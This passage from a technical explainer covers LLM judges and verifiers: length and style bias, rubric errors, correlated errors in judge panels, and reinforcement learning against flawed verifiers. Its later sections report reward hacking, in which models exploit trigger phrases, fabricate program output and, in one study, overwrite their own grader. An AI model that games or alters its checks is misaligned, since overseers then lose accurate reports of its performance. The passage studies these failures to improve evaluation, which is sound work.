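Reply length can still have a large effect on a leaderboard when GPT-4 is the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to go into detail. The researchers then used a statistical model of the judge's preferences to estimate the win rate if both replies were equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. The correction could also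 remove credit for useful detail, but it brought the benchmark's rankings closer to those from human votes.

Style can outweigh accuracy when people or language models judge answers. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had language models and people, including crowd workers, compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reward model trained on such comparisons could learn the same bias.

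Process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning, can also respond to style. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues trained a model to score well with a process reward model, then rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a good part of the gain came from writing style.

The last bias is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Those answers may in fact be better, so an experiment needs an independent measure of quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for a cause by training models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a model was at recognising them, the more strongly it favoured them. One precaution is to use a different model as the judge, though models with similar training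 may favour similar answers.

### Wrong verdicts and bad rubrics

A bad reply can get full marks because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. Suppose a reply to the warfarin question says only that ibuprofen may upset the stomach, and the judge credits it with the warning about bleeding. A better judge would avoid this error. But if another reply gives the warning, suggests asking a pharmacist and then recommends aspirin as a safe alternative, even a perfect judge would award it 7 out of 7. Aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, but the rubric doesn't mention it, which is another example of the specification gap.

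Gupta and Joshi cite figures for both problems. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge's verdicts on single criteria with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that a reply had not met and missed 6.8% of those it had. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Pan and colleagues tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The judges' *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on met criteria and their accuracy on unmet ones, ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%. Guessing would give 50%. The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal on hard items, though the differences would presumably be smaller on ordinary ones.

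Errors in the rubric are harder to count, because the rubric can't be used to find them. To look for them, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge, then had other judges compare its replies with the untrained model's without using a rubric. These other judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. They have biases of their own, so the figure isn't a precise measure of the harm. But a gap this large suggests that the rubric left out much of what makes a reply good, which a more accurate judge applying the same rubric would not have fixed.

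How a rubric is written affects the performance of models trained with it. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that a model had written with and without access to a reference answer. Models trained with the rubrics based on a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, while those trained with the other rubrics scored 32.0. A good answer presumably shows the rubric writer which points are worth checking.

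### The case for learned verifiers

The strongest reason to accept these errors is that there is often no other automated check. A medical conversation or a story would otherwise have to be judged by a person, and people disagree too. Zheng and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. On that kind of question, then, a judge from 2023 already agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than the experts, since the answer most people prefer can still be wrong.

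Learned verifiers can also beat rules on tasks that have an answer key. Zhao and colleagues tested several on VerifyBench, a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong, including numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple choice and short text. The rule-based Math-Verify library was right 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 94.2% and o1 95.7%. On a harder version, Math-Verify was right 76.0% of the time and o1 88.8%. These results are compatible with the opposite result on MATH-500, because answers there are mostly short expressions in a standard notation, which rules handle better than text answers and unusual formats.

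Some learned checks give no verdict. RLPR, for example, measures the probability a model assigns to the reference answer after reading the generator's reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, this score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model that gave verdicts and 61% for a rule. The method still gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

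Stronger judges generally make fewer mistakes. On VerifyBench, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 55.2% for the smallest model to 89.1% at 7 billion parameters and 94.3% at 72 billion. GPT-4 was also far less susceptible to repeated lists than GPT-3.5. But the 72-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one on the harder questions and much worse on empty replies. A very capable judge can also be too strict, as GPT-6 Sol was with faithful formal statements, though rejecting good outputs is better than accepting bad ones if the developer can sample more candidates.

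## Combining several verifiers

Developers often run several verifiers on the same output, hoping that one will catch a mistake that another misses. Three arrangements are common. In a *vote*, several LLM judges each accept or reject the output, and the majority decides. A *weighted combination* gives more weight to the verifiers that seem more reliable. In a *cascade*, a quick check runs first, and a slower one reviews only the remaining outputs. For example, a script might confirm that a program runs before a language model spends ten minutes reviewing it.

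### All, most or any

Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so a wrong output that one verifier accepts is no more likely than any other wrong output to be accepted by another. The developer still has to decide how many of the three must accept an output for it to pass.

| Rule | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Precision if 50% are correct | Precision if 1% are correct |
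|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| All three must accept | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 88% |
| At least two must accept | 97.2% | 2.8% | 97% | 26% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 27.1% | 79% | 4% |

Requiring all three verifiers to accept nearly eliminates false acceptances, but it rejects more than a quarter of correct outputs. This is worthwhile if the generator can try again. Test suites also require every check to pass, as does checking a proof with several independent kernels. Accepting an output when any one verifier accepts it makes sense only if each verifier almost never accepts wrong outputs.

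These figures depend heavily on the verifiers making errors independently. Suppose that 5% of wrong outputs are plausible enough to fool all three verifiers. Each verifier can still have a false acceptance rate of 10%, but the strictest rule now accepts 5% of wrong outputs instead of 0.1%. If 1% of outputs are correct, that rule's precision falls from 88% to 13%.

### How many votes a panel is worth

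In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as more people vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how close a panel of LLM judges comes to this ideal.

The panel had nine AI judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the reference. Individual judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the pairs.

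Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same pairs. The average, φ, was 0.391. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by k, but correlated votes reduce it by less. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would reduce it equally:

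n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

By this measure, nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, and five of them were already equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges can't raise n_eff above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges are less correlated with the rest.

The shared mistakes show up in individual answers. If the nine judges erred independently, multiplying their error rates would give a chance of about 1 in 25,000 that all of them get a pair wrong, so there should have been fewer than one such pair in 1,000, but there were 51. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the 0.02% that independence would predict.

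Kohli repeated the test on three other collections. The prediction in the table is the accuracy the same judges would reach if their errors were independent, after allowing for some items being harder than others.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Comparing sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
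| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) fell to 1.94.

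Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so judges who agree with one another against the human majority may not be wrong. But n_eff was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and RewardBench has definite answers.

Comparing the panel with its best member is also a little unfair, because finding the best member requires labelled data. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. Kohli cites an earlier study in which panels of small models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge to trust, as long as the developer doesn't treat the nine votes as independent.

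Verifiers built on better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

### When more votes lower precision

A majority vote makes the verdict on each output more likely to match the one most judges would give. This helps if most wrong outputs get past only a minority of judges, but it can do harm if they get past most judges.

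Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. Half of the wrong answers are obviously wrong, and every judge rejects them. The other half are plausible, and each judge accepts them 70% of the time.

| | One judge | Majority of nine | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 99.9% | 1.11 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 45.1% | 1.29 |
| Precision if half are correct | 72% | 69% | |

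A majority vote of nine judges accepts more correct answers than a single judge does, but precision falls because the share of wrong answers accepted grows by a larger factor. If each judge accepted the plausible wrong answers only 40% of the time, the majority would accept 13% of all wrong answers instead of 20%, and precision would rise from 82% to 88%.

Iyengar proved the general condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a single judge accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. Voting lowers the ceiling on success from repeated sampling exactly when

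F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁.

A rise in false acceptances alone isn't enough, since true acceptances may rise by more.

The condition explains why extra judge calls were worthwhile on GPQA but not on MATH-500. Each call went to one of eight judges, chosen at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The success rate changed little, between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 0.1, so the main cost was paying for nine calls instead of one. On GPQA, the acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter while that of correct ones rose by 7%, and the success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

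### Judges that read one another's verdicts

Kohli's judges never saw one another's answers. In some systems they do, and this can make their verdicts even less independent.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The pattern is much the same as in Kohli's study, though these models are newer than most of Kohli's. The shared errors persisted after the models went through a rebuttal and a discussion. The researchers also tried six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored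 independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a case from this research in which nine AI adjudicators read AI-written reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of all submissions after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. Some difference is expected because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, and the conference may also have been wrong about some papers.

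A second layer of review often just repeats the first. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the two chairs who decide on a conference submission. An area chair read the paper and four reviews and made a recommendation. A program chair, who had access to the same material, made the decision. For each of 118 real papers, the researchers supplied three vague reviews that argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review that supported it.

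The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. The models would have reached the same decision about 31% of the time from the paper alone, so deference explains only part of this agreement. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, so adding a program chair changed almost no decisions. Telling the chairs to judge independently and to override recommendations that only counted votes reduced the rate of siding with the majority to 28%.

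The models did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In another part of the study, they wrote court rulings after reading arguments in which one lawyer misstated a fact about the case's history. The case file contained the correct fact, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error. A later layer therefore seems more useful when it has its own evidence to check.

### Weighting verifiers

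A majority vote gives every verifier equal weight, which wastes information when some are much better than others. Suppose a strong verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, while three weak verifiers each accept 60% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If the weak verifiers all accept an output and the strong one rejects it, a majority vote accepts it. But if the verifiers' errors are independent, each weak acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 60/40, or 1.5, so all three multiply them by about 3.4. The strong verifier's rejection divides the odds by 19, so it should outweigh the three acceptances.

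Calculating these weights requires knowing how accurate each verifier is. A developer can measure this on labelled examples or estimate it from how often the verifiers agree. The estimate goes wrong if some verifiers share mistakes, because their agreement makes them look reliable. When Kohli applied a standard version of the agreement-based method to the nine judges, accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weights based on known answers raised it from 72.0% to only 72.2%. Across the four collections, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

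Weighting can still work well with other verifiers. Weaver, a method that Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2025, weights many weak verifiers by their estimated accuracy and adds up their scores. In Iyengar's comparison, Weaver's combined scores beat selection by judges on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA. A developer would need some labelled examples from their own task to know which result to expect.

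### Different kinds of check

Combining checks that fail for different reasons should reduce shared errors. A test suite misses bugs that appear only on inputs nobody thought to test, while an LLM judge may overlook a bug because the code looks tidy. There is little reason to expect both to miss the same bugs.

Verifiers may still make correlated mistakes even when the systems built around their language models differ. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with planted errors. Some were single calls to a model, and others were agents with tools. They caught visibly different sets of errors, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, nearly the same range as among Kohli's nine judges (0.16 to 0.60). By the formula above, six reviewers would be worth 3 independent votes at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.6 at 0.54.

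When no verifier can judge a whole answer, a system can check parts of it instead. In *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes 16 candidate answers to a question about a medical image. The system lists the claims they contain, such as the type of scan or the organ it shows. Checking one claim can support some candidates and count against others. The system estimates how much each check would improve the final choice relative to the resources it uses, then runs the check with the highest estimate. It updates the candidates' scores and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

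In principle, this can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect checks, one per claim, identify the right candidate, whereas testing whole candidates takes 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of success.

On four collections of medical questions, the system was only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. It clearly beat checking claims at random on only one collection, VQA-Med, where its gain over the majority vote was within the margin of error. Part of the problem was the checks themselves. The model's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means no ability to separate good candidates from bad ones. Choosing carefully which claims to check can't help much when the checks are this weak, though better checks might make the method worthwhile.

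### Cascades and stacked layers

A cascade mainly saves money. If the expensive verifier runs only on outputs that the cheap one accepted, an output must pass both, so the error rates are the same as under the "all" rule. If it runs only on outputs that the cheap one rejected, passing either is enough, as under the "any" rule.

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so it makes sense to send only their rejections to a second verifier. In the previous section's MATH-500 comparison, the rule accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If the generator is right 80% of the time, a small model used as the second verifier has to check only 28% of the answers.

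The small model has to be strict, though. If the language-model verifier from that comparison did as well on the rule's rejections as it did overall, the cascade would reject only 1.7% of correct answers but accept a third of the wrong ones. A model that accepted half of the correct answers the rule had rejected, and 1% of the wrong ones, would usually be better. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) proposes a longer cascade that combines exact checks with calls to a language model, but the full system has not yet been tested end to end.

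InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a benchmark of six layers stacked on a system that extracts records. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records, without correcting wrong ones. Deterministic checks did better than paid models.

A developer who tracks only accuracy can easily miss this distinction. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 invoices, 900 of them correctly, and the layers withhold 80 wrong records and 70 correct ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 97.6% among the remaining 850, but the number of correct records available falls from 900 to 830. InfoQ recommends tracking this yield as well as accuracy, and improving the extraction before adding checks.

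Letting a model revise its own answers can spoil as many as it corrects. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers to GSM8K problems and spoiled 31 right ones, which lowered its total from 1,220 to 1,216 correct out of 1,319. Many of the attempts ran out of their reasoning budget, so the model might do better with a larger one.

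Withholding is acceptable when outputs are easy to replace. For *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026), researchers generated training examples from documents and had three other models, two of them from the Qwen series, answer the same questions. They discarded, rather than repaired, the examples on which the answers disagreed, because a disagreement could mean either that the original answer was wrong or that the question was too hard for the other models. A company that processes invoices can't discard the 150 withheld records, so somebody will have to read them.

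## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier

In training, unlike in selection, every verdict changes the generator a little, so mistakes can build up. RLVR repeats the same four steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and often divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. This gives each answer its *advantage*.
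4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Most recent studies use a version of this procedure called GRPO.

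Training reinforces whatever answers the verifier accepts, including incorrect ones, because the training program has no separate measure of correctness. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often the verifier makes mistakes than on whether the model can find a mistake and reproduce it.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

A verifier's errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. Correct answers then earn an average reward of τ, and wrong ones earn f. The difference is Youden's index again, J = τ − f, which is 0.8 for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

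Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. If w is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in a simplified model of training it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/s) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers gradually disappear, however noisy the verifier is.
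- If J is zero, training has no direction and the model only drifts.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect verifier but reaches the same result. The formula also implies that a model learns fastest from questions of medium difficulty and learns nothing from questions it never gets right.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and corrupting the test results at random. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs are finite, and noise lowered the scores they reached. Two verifiers with the same J also may not be equally good. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

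A model can still learn when many of its rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training pushed the model towards wrong answers on the reversed questions, but the other 60% outweighed them, and the average J was 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, the average J was zero and the model failed to learn.

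Lv and colleagues think noise does so little damage because even answers with the wrong result contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell because the model kept reconsidering its solutions until it ran out of space to answer.

Other results are less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4. On programming tasks, Plesner and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, found that reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, that errors on individual answers would matter even less than errors on whole questions.

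El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model. Their runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The theory predicts that training with such a penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so a longer run wouldn't necessarily recover the loss.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers rarely err at random, and a model can learn to exploit some of their false acceptances. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that opens with a certain phrase. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when exploiting such errors raises the reward while performance on the real task falls.

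In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly, and then added one specific error to the checker. Each row after the first in the table is a separate training run from the same starting model.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
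|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

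Random errors and the false rejections did limited damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers or the word "Certainly", the model's performance plateaued. The model soon earned a reward for almost every answer, so all the advantages in a group were zero and gave no signal for further improvement.

The collapse with "python" had a different cause. A model that wrote "python" also began to write code, which it couldn't run, and then made up the output, whereas a model that began with "Certainly" could still solve the problem normally. Training rewarded the made-up output, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

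Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 50 three-word phrases. The result depended most on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial answers, and those answers tended to be worse than average. When the checker accepted anything with that phrase, the model ended up repeating its instructions and scored 2%. Answers containing "Let me verify" also tended to be worse, but they made up only 5.9% of the initial answers. The model never learned to exploit that phrase and scored 89%.

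A verifier's error rate before training therefore does not reliably predict how well the trained model will do. In another test, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse than when it accepted errors in both directions, probably because the one-sided error pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

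The error did less harm when it occurred less reliably. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the models ignored the trigger. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the error didn't harm it. The main results also held for a 32-billion-parameter model.

These errors were artificial, but models also find natural ones. In the case described earlier, where a judge accepted "Thought process:" as an answer, 94% of the model's outputs eventually consisted of that phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

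The results can be worse when a model can alter the verifier. In a study by Wu and Tang, also in the survey, models could overwrite the program that graded their code. Phi-4-mini ended up overwriting it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which involved cheating, and two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

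### Errors a model cannot trigger

Some verifier errors depend on the question, and a model can't change which questions it gets. For example, if an answer key is wrong, the model can earn the reward for that question only by giving the key's wrong answer, but this doesn't help it on other questions.

The damage from errors like these tends to grow gradually as the errors become more common. Zhu and Kang, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, replaced correct answers in the answer key with mistakes the model had made. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

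Training against a weak test suite can have little effect on a model's accuracy. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original MBPP tests with training on stricter ones. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.20, and wrong programs that passed didn't become more common over 800 steps. However, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that Zhang could identify by inspecting the tests before training.

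Systematic false rejections may also not do much lasting harm, because models learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo's solution was less useful: it repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English. However, if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from and makes no progress there.

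### How far to optimise a learned score

Before RLVR existed, researchers had studied a similar problem with reward models, called *overoptimisation*. When a model is trained too far to raise a reward model's score, it can get worse by the standard the score is meant to represent.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without relying on human judgments, which would have been too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed. A "gold" reward model played the role of the humans. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the distribution of outputs has changed from that of the starting model. With d as its square root, the improvement in the gold score was

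- d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the improvement from best-of-N selection peaks at 1 when d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4. The reward model's own score doesn't show this decline.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. However, a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

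Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the constants. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

This is because improving a model in this way resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. A developer who lets K grow faster than log M gets no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

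The rule fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These experiments also used a larger reward model in place of people, so the fit may be worse with human preferences.

### A rubric judge under pressure

A model in training can also learn where a rubric judge is too generous. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies reviewed the results but did not influence training.

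Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three reviewers rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Medical: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

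The weak judge's rewards kept rising long after the reviewers' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak medical judge in much the same way.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, they gave full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required both the risk of bleeding and the need to see a doctor, a reply that mentioned only the bleeding risk might get full credit. In another 35%, they credited something the reply only implied or left out. In the rest, they accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required.

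Even with the strong judge, training mainly made replies more complete. The judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model and rated the trained model's replies as less accurate, less relevant and too long. Rubrics that subtract points for false claims might prevent some of these problems.

### Why some wrong answers spread and others fade

Several papers from autumn 2026 try to explain when accepted errors grow. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) starts from the fact that the reward depends only on how many answers the verifier accepts. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up even though the model's rate of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

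They show that the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows when two effects add up to more than zero. One effect always favours errors and strengthens as that share grows. The other depends on what correct answers and accepted errors have in common. If the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even more pronounced in the accepted errors, learning to be correct also teaches the model to make those errors. If the accepted errors lack these features, learning to be correct makes them less likely, and this can outweigh the first effect.

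Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably detect the problem from training records alone, because a verifier that accepts only correct answers and one that accepts some wrong ones can produce the same record of questions, answers and verdicts. The proof allows any accepted answer to be wrong, but in practice a person can often recognise a bad answer, such as an empty one, using knowledge that the verifier didn't supply.

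In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examine how questions affect one another. They trained a tiny model to multiply single digits and had the verifier accept one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. In some runs, each problem had its own wrong answer. In others, several problems shared one, and at the extreme all 64 shared the same one. The error rate was the same in every run.

Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but ended at 16% on average when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for all of them. The results differed because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. If the verifier accepts "99" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63, training mostly teaches the model not to say "99". If it accepts "99" for all 64, there are no rejections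 to discourage that answer. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

The average of 16% is a little misleading, since the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and the median was below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, errors shared by all the problems grew in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors could lead to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Repairs helped more when they fixed mistakes that the model tends to repeat across many questions.

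This might explain why the results above look so different. A keyword that gets answers accepted on every question is a shared error, while a bug that one weak test suite misses usually isn't. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and their model had about 100,000 parameters, so it still needs to be tested on models that people use.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons models gave instead of their final answers. The models explained why a security policy would allow or block an action, and a program calculated exactly which facts determined the decision. The researchers could therefore train with a flawed verifier and still measure the true quality of every explanation.

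One flawed verifier checked only whether the facts a model cited were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one case, it cited eight facts when only three mattered. The model's score from this verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check raised the true score to 0.871.

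The model learned almost nothing from a verifier that checked only the decision, because the model already got the decision right and all the rewards in the group were the same in 137 of 150 steps. Random errors weakened learning, while verifiers that still ranked explanations in roughly the right order did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which pattern would occur by testing the verifier beforehand and running a short pilot, but the amount of damage varied when they repeated the experiment.

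### Remedies and what researchers tested them against

Gupta and Joshi found no single remedy that works against random errors, errors that depend on the question, and exploitable errors. The table combines results from their survey with those of Egashira and colleagues.

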